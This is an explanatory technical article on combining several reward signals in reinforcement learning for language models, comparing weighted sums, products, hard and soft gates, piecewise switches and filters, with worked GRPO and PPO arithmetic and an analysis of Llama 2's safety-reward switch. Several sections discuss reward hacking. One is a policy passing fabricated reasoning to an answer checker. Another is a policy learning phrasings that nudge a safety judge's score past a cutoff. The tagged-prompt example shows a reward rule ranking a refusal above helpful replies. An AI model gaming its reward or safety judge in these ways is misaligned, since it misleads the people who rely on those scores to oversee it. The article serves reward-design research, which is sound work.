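# Combining several reward signals by gates, piecewise rules and judge filters in language model training

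## Several reward signals and one training score

Developers first train a language model to continue text from a very large corpus, then usually fine-tune it on example conversations, and in many cases then apply reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to prompts, an evaluator gives each response a score, called the reward, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The model being trained is called the policy, meaning a probability distribution over the responses it could give to a prompt.

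Most developers care about more than one property of a response. An assistant should be helpful without giving dangerous instructions, and a solution to a maths problem should be correct without being too long. For example, *CONCUR* (2026) trains one policy on mathematics, code, instruction following and writing together. The mathematics reward is a correctness check, the code reward is the share of unit tests that the program passes, and the other two tasks use lists of criteria. Every task also has a length reward, and writing has a further score from a model of human preferences.

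These signals have to be combined into one number before the policy can learn from them. The obvious method is a weighted sum, which multiplies each signal by a fixed weight and adds the results. The alternatives use one signal to determine whether another counts, which signal counts, or whether the response enters training.

### Where the scores come from

Most rewards come from a reward model, a verifier or a judge.

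*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta trained reward models on human comparisons. Annotators compared pairs of responses to the same prompt. Meta then took a copy of the chat model, replaced the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single score r, and trained it with the loss −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), where σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The loss shrinks as the preferred response's score rises relative to the rejected one's. Meta trained separate models for helpfulness and safety because the two goals sometimes conflict, which makes it hard for one model to score both well. The resulting scores are rough. On held-out safety pairs, the safety model agreed with the annotators 64.5% of the time. Agreement was 94.3% when annotators had called one response significantly better, and 55.3%, close to chance, when they saw almost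 no difference.

A verifier is a program that checks a response, for instance by running unit tests or comparing the final answer with a known one. It is more reliable than a reward model on what it checks, but it checks little. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), points out that answer checkers ignore the intermediate steps, so a guess with invented reasoning can get as high a reward as a sound derivation.

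A judge is a language model prompted to grade a response or to say whether it meets some condition. In *FACES*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a model for emotional-support conversations and have a judge grade each reply from 1 to 5. Because a judge's grade can depend on the prompt's wording, they use three wordings of the same prompt, rescale the grades to the range 0 to 1 and average them. A judge is cheap and flexible, but it carries over the biases of its underlying model.

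### How a score changes the policy

Reinforcement learning for language models mostly uses policy-gradient methods. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard form. The update takes the direction in parameter space that would make the sampled output more likely and multiplies it by the advantage, which measures how much better that output did than expected. A positive advantage makes the output more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

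Policy gradients use the reward only as that number and do not differentiate it, so a reward function can contain jumps, if-statements and calls to outside programs. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book about small training runs that failed, recommends smooth gates partly because they keep the reward differentiable, which policy gradients do not require. Verma's better reason is that a graded score gives an almost-correct response a higher reward than a hopeless one, and these methods learn from differences between responses.

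Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm in the 2017 paper, limits the incentive to change the policy too much in one round. Let ρ be the probability of an output under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and let A be the advantage. PPO maximizes min(ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A), where "clip" keeps ρ within the given range and ε is typically 0.2. With that ε, once an output with a positive advantage has become 20% more likely, raising its probability further doesn't increase the objective in that round. PPO also needs a second network, the value function, to estimate the expected score. This network is typically about as large as the policy.

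Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops the second network. It samples a group of responses to each prompt, 64 in the original runs, and scores each against the others:

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose four responses earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If only one response succeeds, its advantage rises to about 1.73 and the three failures get about −0.58 each. If all four earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and, as *RePO* (2025) points out, the group contributes almost no learning signal. Any rule that gives many identical scores, such as all zeros, has this problem. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) calls GRPO the workhorse for training on verifiable rewards, so the problem is common.

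Both algorithms take a single reward, and one update cannot make an output both more and less likely. If an output scores badly on safety and well on helpfulness, the two scores have to be combined somehow. A developer can postpone this step but not avoid it. GDPO, a variant of GRPO, standardizes each signal within the group before taking the weighted sum. Ren and colleagues apply separate scores to separate parts of a response, so that the score for support strategy applies to the passage where the model plans its strategy. Each token (a word or piece of a word) still ends up with one number.

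Most recipes add a penalty for drifting from the starting model, usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give every output the same probability and grows as their probabilities diverge. Training then maximizes r − β·KL, where β sets how strong the penalty is. Touvron and colleagues add the penalty to make training more stable and to make the policy less likely to reach responses that score well with the reward model but badly with people. They set β to 0.01 for their smaller models and 0.005 for the larger ones. *DeepSeekMath* puts the penalty in the loss instead of the reward, with a coefficient of 0.04, and later accounts of GRPO treat it as optional. Where the penalty is present, the size of the combined reward matters as well as how it ranks responses, because a reward that is small next to the penalty barely changes the policy.

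### The combination rules, on four responses

In this example, four responses to one prompt each receive two signals, quality q and safety s, both between 0 and 1. Response A (q = 0.9, s = 0.1) is a very good answer but too unsafe to send. Response B (0.5, 0.5) is in the middle on both signals. Response C (0.2, 0.95) is harmless but nearly useless. Response D (0.6, 0.4) is a little better than B and a little less safe. Any rule that needs a cutoff uses 0.3.

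| Rule | Formula | A (0.9, 0.1) | B (0.5, 0.5) | C (0.2, 0.95) | D (0.6, 0.4) | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 0.5·q + 0.5·s | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.575 | 0.50 | C |
| Product | q·s | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.24 | B |
| Minimum | min(q, s) | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.40 | B |
| Hard gate on safety | q if s ≥ 0.3, else 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.60 | D |
| Piecewise switch | q if s ≥ 0.3, else s | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.60 | D |
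| Conjunction | 1 if q ≥ 0.3 and s ≥ 0.3, else 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | B and D |
| Filter on safety | keep if s ≥ 0.3, else discard | discard | keep | keep | keep | no ranking |

A weighted sum sets a fixed exchange rate between quality and safety. At equal weights, the nearly useless C wins, and the dangerous A ties with B and D. A wins if quality gets more than about 0.55 of the weight, and C wins if it gets less. Most people would probably prefer B or D, but no choice of weights ranks either first, because a sum rewards an extreme score on one signal enough to beat a moderate score on both.

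A signal's influence on the total also depends on its scale, which the weights don't show. *SAW* (2026) uses an equal-weight sum as its baseline on a tool-calling task where the format check gives 0 or 1 and the correctness score runs from −3 to 3, so correctness can move the total six times as far as format can.

In a product, halving either signal halves the reward, and a zero on either makes the reward zero. When all the scores lie between 0 and 1, the product never exceeds its smallest factor, so a response can't earn a high reward by being strong on one signal and terrible on another. But the product also multiplies scoring errors. B beats D by 0.25 to 0.24, and the order would reverse if a judge gave D a safety score of 0.42 instead of 0.40. Each extra signal scored below 1 also shrinks the product: five scores of 0.8 multiply to 0.33. Ren and colleagues avoid multiplying everything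 for this reason. They average three scores for how well the model understood the user, multiply that average by the scores for support strategy and for the final reply, and give zero to any response in the wrong format. Their reward combines a sum, a product and a gate, which is fairly typical in practice.

The minimum depends only on the weakest signal, so raising B's quality from 0.5 to 0.9 would leave its score at 0.5. It suits a developer who worries about the worst property of each response, but it assumes that 0.5 on one scale is as bad as 0.5 on the other. Putting both signals on a 0-to-1 range does not make that true, as Ren and colleagues concede about their own scores.

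A hard gate makes safety a minimum requirement. A response below the cutoff earns no reward, and extra safety above the cutoff adds nothing, so C's 0.95 counts no more than 0.31 would. D wins because it is the best answer among those that pass the gate. Whether its 0.4 counts as safe enough depends entirely on where the developer set the cutoff.

A gate can also control a side signal, a secondary reward such as brevity that should matter only once the main goal is met. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) defines the reward as R + λ·P if R = 1 and as R otherwise, where R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, P is the length term and λ is its weight. The paper also shows that when the main reward is always 0 or 1, multiplying the side signal by it is equivalent to gating on it. With partial credit, the product acts as a soft gate, which lets through more of the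 side signal as the main reward rises. Verma uses the soft gate F1·σ(F1), where F1 measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer. This gate lets through none of the side rewards at an F1 of 0, about 31% at 0.5 and 73% at 1.

The piecewise switch gives the same winner as the hard gate but scores the failures differently. A gets its safety score of 0.1 instead of zero, so less unsafe responses still score higher than more unsafe ones, which gives the policy a signal to improve. Llama 2 switched between its safety and helpfulness models in this way. The drawback is that scores from two different evaluators now share one scale. A response with a safety score of 0.25 fails the cutoff but still beats C, which passes it and gets only 0.2 for quality.

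A conjunction requires a response to pass every check and gives the same reward to all that do. B and D both get 1, so the training signal no longer distinguishes between them.

With a filter, the developer keeps the responses that pass and trains on them as examples, without giving them a score. This method is known as rejection-sampling fine-tuning. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version that keeps correct answers, while Touvron and colleagues sampled several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Giving a response zero in a GRPO group with better responses makes it less likely. If the developer discards it instead, no update acts on it directly, and it becomes rarer only because the kept responses become more common.

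### Reward hacking and compensation

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing better at the intended task. Any evaluator gives some very different responses the same score, and training pushes the policy towards whichever of them is easiest to produce. Wang and colleagues give the example of a valid proof and a fabricated argument that get the same score from a flawed checker.

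Compensation means that a high score on one signal makes up for a low score on another. It can happen even when no single evaluator is flawed. Ren and colleagues worry that, in emotional support, a model can read the user's feelings correctly, choose a poor way to help, and still get a high total score.

Verma trained a search agent on a weighted sum of answer correctness, grounding in the retrieved text, and penalties for tool cost, repeated searches and malformed calls. Every term counted whether or not the answer was right. Around step 1,000, the training score was near 0.50 and grounding was about 88%, but exact-match accuracy on held-out questions had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. Raising the output length limit did not stop the collapse that followed. Verma blames the form of the reward. The figures fit that explanation, but they come from one practitioner's record of one agent, and by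 the calculation in Verma's book, establishing a five-point difference between two set-ups takes about sixteen runs of each.

Replacing the sum with a gate removes this kind of compensation, but it also makes the score depend more on the signal that controls the gate. Suppose the policy finds a phrasing that raises the safety judge's score for A from 0.1 to 0.3. A's training score would rise from 0.50 to 0.60 under the equal sum, but from 0 to 0.9 under the hard gate, the highest score any of the four responses could get.

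## Deciding between a weighted sum and a gate

A weighted sum is suitable when a gain in one signal can reasonably make up for a loss in another, while a gate is better for a signal that has no value until another one passes, as when brevity matters only in a correct answer. However, a gate gives the model no guidance for improving failing responses, and on hard prompts most responses fail.

Under GRPO, a weighted sum doesn't produce the right training signal even when the main weight is so large that the side signal can only break ties, although it ranks responses correctly.

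### What a large weight does

Let c be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, let s be a side signal between 0 and 1, and let the reward be c + λ·s. If λ is below 1, every correct answer outranks every wrong one, because the lowest reward for a correct answer is 1 and the highest for a wrong answer is λ. The reward therefore ranks answers by correctness first and uses s only to break ties.

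The argument holds only if the side signal is bounded and the main signal moves in steps. If c is the share of ten unit tests passed, λ must be below 0.1, the size of one step. If c is continuous, no positive λ is small enough, because two responses can always differ on c by less than λ.

With λ = 0.1, a GRPO group of four wrong answers with side signals 0, 0, 1 and 1 gets rewards of 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.1. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.05, so the advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1. A group of two wrong and two correct answers with equal side signals would get the same advantages, so the update pushes the policy towards a wrong answer with a good side signal as hard as it would towards a correct answer. Cutting λ to 0.001 doesn't help, because the deviations from the mean and the standard deviation shrink by the same factor.

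The weight keeps the side signal's effect small when a group contains both correct and wrong answers. Suppose two answers are correct, with side signals 1 and 0, and two are wrong, also with side signals 1 and 0. Their rewards are 1.1, 1.0, 0.1 and 0, which normalize to advantages of +1.09, +0.90, −0.90 and −1.09. The side signal changes the advantage by about 0.2, while correctness changes it by about 2.

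The harm from the sum therefore depends on how many groups are all correct or all wrong. At a pass rate of 10%, a group of four samples is all wrong 66% of the time, and a group of sixteen 19% of the time. *PAPO* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on a correct-or-wrong reward and found that the share of samples with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69% during training. If the reward had included an ungated side signal, that signal alone would have set the direction of the update in the groups with zero advantage.

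When a reward model gives nearly identical scores to a whole group, the differences between them may be noise. Dividing by the tiny standard deviation then turns small errors into large updates, which *Pref-GRPO* (2025), a paper on image generation, calls an "illusory advantage".

The problem can be worse when training agents. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes a GRPO set-up that treats every step of an agent's episode as a separate sample, so the pool has up to 200 members instead of four. This raises the largest possible advantage from 1.5 to about 14. The paper reports advantages with magnitudes of 5 to 9 and shows that a side reward can dominate the update even when it is a small part of the episode's total reward.

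Tuning the weight is therefore a poor way to set priorities, and some direct evidence supports this. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on correctness plus a reward for staying under 4,000 tokens. Under GRPO, lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, by less than half a percentage point. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly raised it. They attribute the weak effect to length being much easier to improve than correctness. Normalization can't be the whole explanation, because the weight also had little effect under their own method, GDPO, whose normalization preserves the weight.

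### What the gate changes, and where it stops helping

The main argument for a gate under GRPO is that a group containing only wrong answers has no effect on the policy. With the gated reward c + λ·c·s, the four wrong answers all earn 0, so every advantage is 0.

When all four answers are correct, however, the gate is open and the rewards are 1, 1, 1.1 and 1.1, so the advantages are again −1, −1, +1 and +1. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, which introduced Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR³), proves a general version of this result for length. If every response in a group has the maximum task reward, the longest one has the lowest rescaled reward. Its reward can't be above the group average, so a fully correct answer gets a negative advantage (or zero, if all lengths are equal) however weak the length penalty is. The paper drops such groups from training.

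Keeping groups in which every sampled answer is correct is also defensible, because the developer wants shorter answers next. If shorter answers begin to fail, mixed groups will return. But λ no longer controls how hard the policy moves towards brevity.

A milder version appears in groups that are nearly all correct. Suppose 15 of 16 answers are correct and 12 of those 15 earn the side reward. The mean is 1.0125, so the three correct answers without the side reward, at 1.0, fall below it and get an advantage of about −0.05. Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *GDEPO*, analyse the same problem for ungated sums in automated theorem proving. They claim that a correct answer gets a negative advantage exactly when the correct answers' average reward is below the group mean. That condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the problem is more common than it implies. In the group of 16, the correct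 answers average 1.08, which is above the group mean, but three of them still get a negative advantage.

A developer can also leave the reward as a sum and change how the algorithm computes the advantage. There are at least three ways to do this:

- Dr.GRPO, whose formula *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) sets beside GRPO's, subtracts the group mean and does not divide by the standard deviation.
- GDPO takes its weighted sum over separately standardized signals and then rescales the result across the whole batch of prompts.
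- Yan and colleagues let the verifier set the sign of the advantage and the side signals set its size. A correct answer gets between 0 and 1, and a wrong one between −1 and 0. Above a chosen pass rate, their method goes back to ordinary GRPO on the side signals.

The table applies each rule to groups of four with λ = 0.1. In the first two columns of results, the side signals are 0, 0, 1 and 1.

| Rule | All wrong | All correct | Two wrong, two correct, side signals all 0 |
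|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, GRPO | −1, −1, +1, +1 | −1, −1, +1, +1 | −1, −1, +1, +1 |
| Gate, GRPO | 0, 0, 0, 0 | −1, −1, +1, +1 | −1, −1, +1, +1 |
| Sum, no division by standard deviation | −0.05, −0.05, +0.05, +0.05 | −0.05, −0.05, +0.05, +0.05 | −0.5, −0.5, +0.5, +0.5 |
| Sum, signals standardized separately (before the batch step) | −0.1, −0.1, +0.1, +0.1 | −0.1, −0.1, +0.1, +0.1 | −1, −1, +1, +1 |
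| Verifier sets the sign | −1, −1, 0, 0 | −1, −1, +1, +1 | −0.5, −0.5, +0.5, +0.5 |

The division exaggerates a small side signal, but the model may not learn that signal without it. Dropping the division restores the ten-to-one ratio that the developer asked for, but this failed when Liu and colleagues tried it on tool calling with Qwen2.5-1.5B, using format and correctness rewards on the same scales as in *SAW*. Across five runs, the model matched GDPO on the correctness reward during training but never learned the format. None of its test outputs had the correct format, compared with 76% under ordinary GRPO.

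GDPO's batch step also weakens its protection. If every group in a batch is uniform, dividing by the batch's standard deviation turns ±0.1 back into ±1. If half the groups are mixed, ±0.1 becomes about ±0.14.

### GR³'s two propositions

The GR³ paper expresses the difference between adding and multiplying in two formulas. R is the main reward and S is the side score, both between 0 and 1. Within a group, μ is a mean, σ is a standard deviation, and σ_RS is the covariance of R and S, which is positive when they tend to rise together.

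The first proposition covers the additive reward R + λS. Its advantage is

A = [(R − μ_R) + λ(S − μ_S)] / √(σ_R² + λ²σ_S² + 2λσ_RS)

The side score's deviation from the mean is multiplied by the same λ whether the response is good or bad. If R is the same for the whole group, σ_R and σ_RS are both zero, and the formula reduces to (S − μ_S)/σ_S, which no longer depends on λ. The example of the four wrong answers is a case of this.

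The second proposition covers the product RS. Start by writing RS as μ_S·R + R(S − μ_S), then subtract the group's mean, E[RS] = μ_Rμ_S + σ_RS. This gives

A = [R(S − μ_S) + μ_S(R − μ_R) − σ_RS] / √Var(RS)

Each response's own R multiplies its deviation in the side score S, so a response with R = 0 gains nothing from a good side score, while one with R = 1 gets the full effect. The paper concludes that length control is weak while rewards are low and becomes stronger as the policy improves.

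That holds for responses within one group but not between groups. Suppose four poor responses all have R = 0.1. The numerator is 0.1(S − μ_S) and the denominator is 0.1σ_S, so the 0.1 cancels just as λ did. A soft gate fully closes only when the main reward is exactly zero. This happens often with a correctness check but almost never with reward-model scores squeezed into the range from 0 to 1, so a group of equally bad chat responses still gets a full-strength signal about length.

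### What a gated reward pays for on average

For a single prompt, let p be the probability that a response passes, m the mean side signal among passing responses, and n the mean side signal among failing ones. A failing response contributes nothing to the gated side term, so

E[c·s] = p·E[s given c = 1] + (1 − p)·0 = p·m

A fraction p of responses pass (c = 1) and the rest fail (c = 0). The side signal s averages m among responses that pass and n among those that fail. The gated side reward c·s therefore averages pm, and the full gated reward c + λ·c·s averages p(1 + λm). The weighted sum c + λs averages p + λpm + λ(1 − p)n, where the last term is what the policy can earn from the side signal while failing. At a pass rate of 10%, nine in ten responses fail and can earn it.

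The weighted sum and the gate differ in how far the pass rate can fall before the average reward drops, if a policy's side signal goes from always 0 to perfect. With λ = 0.1, the sum allows a fall of 10 percentage points at any pass rate, so a policy could go from 20% to 10% correct and keep the same average reward. The gate allows a fall of p·λ/(1 + λ) from a pass rate of p, which is 1.8 points at 20% and 7.3 points at 80%. The gate therefore protects correctness much more than the sum does on hard prompts, but is only slightly stricter on easy ones.

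*Multi-Reward Hacking* uses a standard definition under which a reward is hackable if some change of policy raises it while lowering the true objective. If the true objective is correctness alone, both the weighted sum and the gate are hackable. With the gate, a change that raises the reward can lower the pass rate by at most a fixed fraction of its current value, about 9% for λ = 0.1.

These averages describe the raw reward. GRPO rescales the rewards within each group before it updates the policy, so the averages show which trade-offs the reward allows, not how quickly training would make them.

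### HERO: bands set by the verifier

A gate on correctness is only as reliable as its verifier. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, tested several verifiers on 750 responses to mathematics problems whose answers are hard to compare. One widely used rule-based library accepted 1.6% of the wrong answers but only 38.6% of the correct ones. A mathematics reward model, at its loosest cutoff, accepted 91.7% of the correct answers but also 46.4% of the wrong ones.

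Their method, HERO, uses both. It splits each group by the verifier's verdict and rescales the reward-model scores within each part to a number u from 0 to 1. The reward is then

−α + 2αu for an answer the verifier rejects, and 1 − β + 2βu for one it accepts.

With α = β = 0.05, used for easily checked problems, rejected answers score between −0.05 and 0.05 and accepted ones between 0.95 and 1.05. For harder data, both bands widen to 0.1. No reward-model score can lift a rejected answer above an accepted one.

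HERO is closer to a sum than to a gate. When α and β are both 0.05, the formula is the verdict plus 0.1·u, minus a constant that GRPO's normalization removes. In a group where the verifier rejects every answer, the reward model alone determines the advantages, as the side signal did with the four wrong answers. Tao and colleagues intend this, because it lets the policy learn from groups where the verifier alone gives no signal. This is reasonable only to the extent that the reward model can tell a nearly correct solution from a hopeless one.

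HERO's results suggest that a gate can outperform a weighted sum. After training on 2,000 easily checked problems, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 62.0% on four mathematics benchmarks with HERO, 58.3% with the verifier alone and 56.4% with the reward model alone. Plain weighted sums of the two signals scored between 55.9% and 58.7%, depending on the weight. Most of the gain came from grading the rejected answers. Using a band only for rejected answers raised the average from 59.4% to 61.4%, while using one only for accepted answers raised it to 60.3%. On a test set of hard-to-check problems, the band for rejected answers raised accuracy from 62.2% to 68.4%, but each figure on that set has a standard error of about 3 points because it has only 250 problems with one sampled answer each.

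HERO also multiplies all the rewards in a group by a weight that grows with the spread of the reward-model scores, to emphasize difficult prompts. The effect of this weighting is harder to explain, because standard GRPO would cancel any factor shared by the whole group. Tao and colleagues report that it adds 1.2 points on the easily checked benchmarks, which could be noise or the result of a different normalization in their code.

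### Negative numbers, shifts and scale in products

Multiplying rewards is reliable only when every factor is zero or positive. If a wrong answer scores −1 instead of 0, multiplying by a brevity score gives a short wrong answer −0.9 and a rambling one −0.1, so the rambling answer gets the higher reward. Two negative factors are worse, since a response that scores −2 on both signals gets +4. Raw reward-model scores can be negative. In its chat experiments, the GR³ paper subtracts the score of a reference response and passes the difference through a sigmoid, which maps it to between 0 and 1. The stated purpose is more stable training, but the sigmoid also keeps the factor positive. The drawback is that it nearly erases differences between very good responses, or between very bad ones.

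A hard gate can also reward a model for failing it. In the tool-calling task, the correctness score can be as low as −3. If a developer gated this score on format and gave 0 for a broken format, a model likely to make a bad tool call would score higher by breaking the format. To prevent this, the score for failing a gate has to be no higher than the lowest score a passing response can get.

Doubling one signal increases its influence in a weighted sum but doesn't change how a product ranks responses. Adding a constant to a signal, such as a reward model's output, doesn't affect the ranking in a sum but can reverse it in a product. For example, a response with signals 0.2 and 0.9 has a product of 0.18, so it loses to a response with signals 0.4 and 0.5, whose product is 0.20. If 1 is added to the first signal of both, the products become 1.08 and 0.70, and the first response wins. A developer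 who multiplies signals therefore has to decide what zero means for each one.

### The price of a closed gate

When every sample in a group fails, the gate keeps the side signal from affecting the policy, but the policy also learns nothing from that group. At a pass rate of 5% with eight samples per prompt, about two thirds of groups fail entirely, so the prompts that need the most training contribute the least training signal.

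The most direct remedy is more sampling. Yan and colleagues resample a prompt until one answer passes or the attempts run out. In the same example, up to three rounds would cut the share of prompts without a success from 66% to 29%. In theorem proving, resampling alone raised the number of solved problems on PutnamBench, a set of 644 university competition problems, from 25 to 36. The extra samples use more compute, and they can't help where the pass rate is practically zero.

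For groups in which every answer is correct, *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) analyses adding artificial samples with zero reward, which gives the correct answers a positive advantage again. By the same arithmetic, one added zero would also reduce the effect of the side signal, and the four correct answers that had −1, −1, +1 and +1 would get 0.38, 0.38, 0.62 and 0.62. But the advantage of a correct answer keeps growing with each added zero, and the paper reports that a larger advantage did not lead to better performance.

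### When a sum is the better choice

The four wrong answers are a problem because their side signal is unrelated to correctness. If it were related, rewarding it in wrong answers would be useful, and the gate would discard that information. So the choice between a weighted sum and a gate depends on whether a failing response that scores higher on the side signal is closer to passing.

A weighted sum usually suits partial credit, since a program that passes eight of ten tests is generally closer to working than one that passes none. A sum also suits two signals that agree, such as valid tool-call format and a correct call, because the call can't work without the format. In GR³'s first formula, this agreement appears as a positive covariance, and the two signals then mostly reinforce the same responses. If the developer doesn't prioritize either of two properties and would accept a little less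 of one for more of the other, a sum expresses that preference without the distortion a gate would introduce.

Agreement at the start of training may not last. When Tao and colleagues trained on the reward model alone, using problems that the verifier could not check, the average reward model score rose from below 5 to above 30 within 100 steps. Accuracy on a standard mathematics benchmark fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100 and close to zero by step 150. A developer who relies on agreement should keep measuring it on held-out problems during training.

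A single reward can add some signals and gate others. For code, Liu and colleagues give partial credit for the share of tests passed and, if every test passes, add a reward for staying under the length limit. In a second version, they also add an ungated reward for running without errors, which a program must do to pass any test. On the CodeContests benchmark with GRPO, that addition cut the share of programs that crashed or failed to compile from 14.1% to 3.9%, and the average share of tests passed rose from 63.2% to 65.6%. The share of overlong answers also rose, from 14.2% to 19.3%.

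## Writing a piecewise rule: the Llama 2 safety switch

The standard example of a piecewise switch comes from Llama 2. Touvron and colleagues published the formula with its constants, so anyone can calculate what it rewards, including things Meta probably did not intend to reward.

### Why Meta trained two reward models

Touvron and colleagues give two examples of the conflict between helpfulness and safety. An explanation of how to set up a Ponzi scheme scored 0.98 for helpfulness and 0.21 for safety. A refusal to explain how to sell customers cars that don't run scored 0.20 for helpfulness and 0.95 for safety. A single reward model would have to score the fuller answer higher on most prompts and the refusal higher on some, so it would also have to distinguish adversarial prompts from the rest.

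Each of Meta's two reward models agreed with annotators more often than the other on its own kind of data, but the helpfulness model had the larger lead. On helpfulness comparisons, the helpfulness model agreed with annotators 63.2% of the time and the safety model 56.2%. On safety comparisons, the safety model agreed 64.5% of the time and the helpfulness model 62.8%, so training a separate safety model brought a small gain of 1.7 percentage points.

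The safety model had another advantage, which matters more for a switch, because its training helped give its scores a fixed meaning. The usual training loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so it does not fix what a score of 0.15 means, as a fixed cutoff requires. Meta added a second loss that taught the safety model to separate safe responses from unsafe ones, which raised the share of unsafe responses scoring below 0.5 from 73.0% to 90.4%.

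The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) instead describes a single reward model that receives a different system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) for each domain, telling it which standard to apply. These prompts raised its accuracy from 72.1% to 77.2% on a set of mathematics problems. Accuracy rose less on the two goals that led Meta to split its models, from 73.3% to 75.1% on a helpfulness set and from 72.5% to 73.2% on a harmlessness set.

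### The rule

Let S be the safety score and H the helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1. Meta had tagged the prompts in its training set that might elicit unsafe responses. The combined score c is

c = S, if the prompt has a safety tag or S < 0.15

c = H, otherwise

and the reward is

r = whiten(ln(c / (1 − c))) − β·KL

The logarithm is the logit function, which reverses the sigmoid and recovers the reward model's original unbounded output. It maps 0.5 to 0, 0.9 to 2.20 and 0.99 to 4.60, so it stretches differences near 0 and 1. Whitening subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. Touvron and colleagues found whitening important for stable training and for keeping the reward in proportion to the KL penalty.

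Whitening comes after the switch, so it does not put the two models' scores on a common scale. The mismatch does little harm across prompts, because PPO's value network learns to predict the score for each one. It matters when responses to the same untagged prompt fall on different sides of the cutoff, because PPO then compares one response's safety score with another's helpfulness score.

### What the cutoff catches

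Touvron and colleagues chose 0.15 as the cutoff for filtering unsafe responses. They report a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.55 on Meta's safety test set, meaning that 11% of the flagged responses were safe and the cutoff missed 45% of the unsafe ones.

The reward model scored 90.4% of unsafe responses below 0.5 but only 55% below the 0.15 cutoff, so the cutoff misses about 35% that the model did not rate as safe. On an untagged prompt, each of these would get its helpfulness score. One example is the Ponzi scheme explanation, which the paper treats as unsafe. Its safety score of 0.21 is above the cutoff, so without a tag it would earn the logit of its helpfulness score of 0.98, which is +3.89. With a tag it would earn the logit of its safety score, which is −1.32.

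The test set is also a poor guide to how the cutoff performs in training. Annotators wrote its prompts to provoke unsafe responses, and these are the prompts that Meta would tag. The cutoff has no effect on tagged prompts, because the rule always uses the safety score for them. It matters only on untagged prompts, where unsafe responses are presumably much rarer.

By a rough calculation, the cutoff's precision could be much lower on untagged prompts. In Meta's safety data, one response was unsafe in 18% of the pairs and both were unsafe in 35%, so 44% of all responses were unsafe. If the test set had the same mix, the published figures imply that the cutoff flagged about 5% of the safe responses. If only 1% of responses to untagged prompts are unsafe, and the cutoff flags the same shares of safe and unsafe responses as in the test set, then among 10,000 responses it would flag 55 unsafe ones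 and about 530 safe ones, a precision of about 0.09. The true figure is probably better, since safe answers to ordinary questions should score higher than safe answers to provocative ones, but 0.89 is not a reasonable estimate for these prompts.

### The jump at the cutoff

Suppose a response to an untagged prompt has a safety score of 0.149. This is below the cutoff, so its reward before whitening is the logit of 0.149, or −1.74. If a small change of wording raises the safety score to 0.151, the reward is computed from the helpfulness score instead. A helpfulness score of 0.9 gives a reward of +2.20, but a score of 0.05 gives −2.94, which is lower than the reward for the original, slightly less safe response.

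When a response's safety score rises past the cutoff, its reward goes up if its helpfulness score is above 0.15 and down if it is below 0.15. The drop is clearly a flaw, because the policy can increase its reward by making a useless answer slightly less safe. It probably matters little in practice, since it only affects responses that are both nearly useless and close to the cutoff.

The upward jump is likely to matter more. An increase of 0.002 in the output of a rough safety model raises the reward by 3.94. If the logits in a batch have a standard deviation of 2, the jump is still 1.97 after whitening. To cancel it, the KL divergence would have to reach 197 at β = 0.01, the value for the 7B and 13B models, or 394 at β = 0.005, the value for the 34B and 70B models. So the penalty does little to stop the policy from learning phrasings that lift the safety score just over the cutoff.

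A developer can remove the downward case by keeping all failing scores below all passing ones, as HERO's bands do with a verifier. For untagged prompts, one such rule uses S when S is below 0.15 and 0.15 + 0.85·H otherwise. The useless answer then gets 0.19, which is above 0.149. The upward jump remains and grows slightly, from 3.94 to 4.12 at a helpfulness of 0.9, because 0.15 + 0.85·H is above H whenever H is below 1.

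### Tagged prompts

On a tagged prompt, the rule uses only the safety model's score, so a short refusal can earn as much as a careful answer that is equally safe. On test pairs in which both responses were safe, the safety model agreed with annotators only 56.9% of the time. Meta had mixed 10% helpfulness data into its training, which helped on these pairs in particular, so the safety score contains some information about helpfulness, but not much.

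One of the paper's examples shows how much the tag matters. Touvron and colleagues trained several versions of the model with increasing amounts of safety data and printed their replies to a user who wanted spicy jokes for a comedy roast, with both scores for each reply. The last two columns show the result of applying the Llama 2 rule to those scores, before whitening.

| Reply | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward without a tag | Reward with a tag |
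|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh jokes (1% of the safety data) | 0.05 | 0.65 | −2.94 | −2.94 |
| Milder jokes and a reminder not to hurt anyone (10%) | 0.18 | 0.66 | +0.66 | −1.52 |
| An objection, then gentle jokes (25%) | 0.91 | 0.48 | −0.08 | +2.31 |
| A refusal (100%) | 0.93 | 0.38 | −0.49 | +2.59 |

Without a tag, the milder jokes rank highest and the cutoff puts the harsh ones last, which is probably what most users would want. With a tag, the refusal ranks highest and the order of the other three replies reverses. The paper does not state whether this prompt had a tag.

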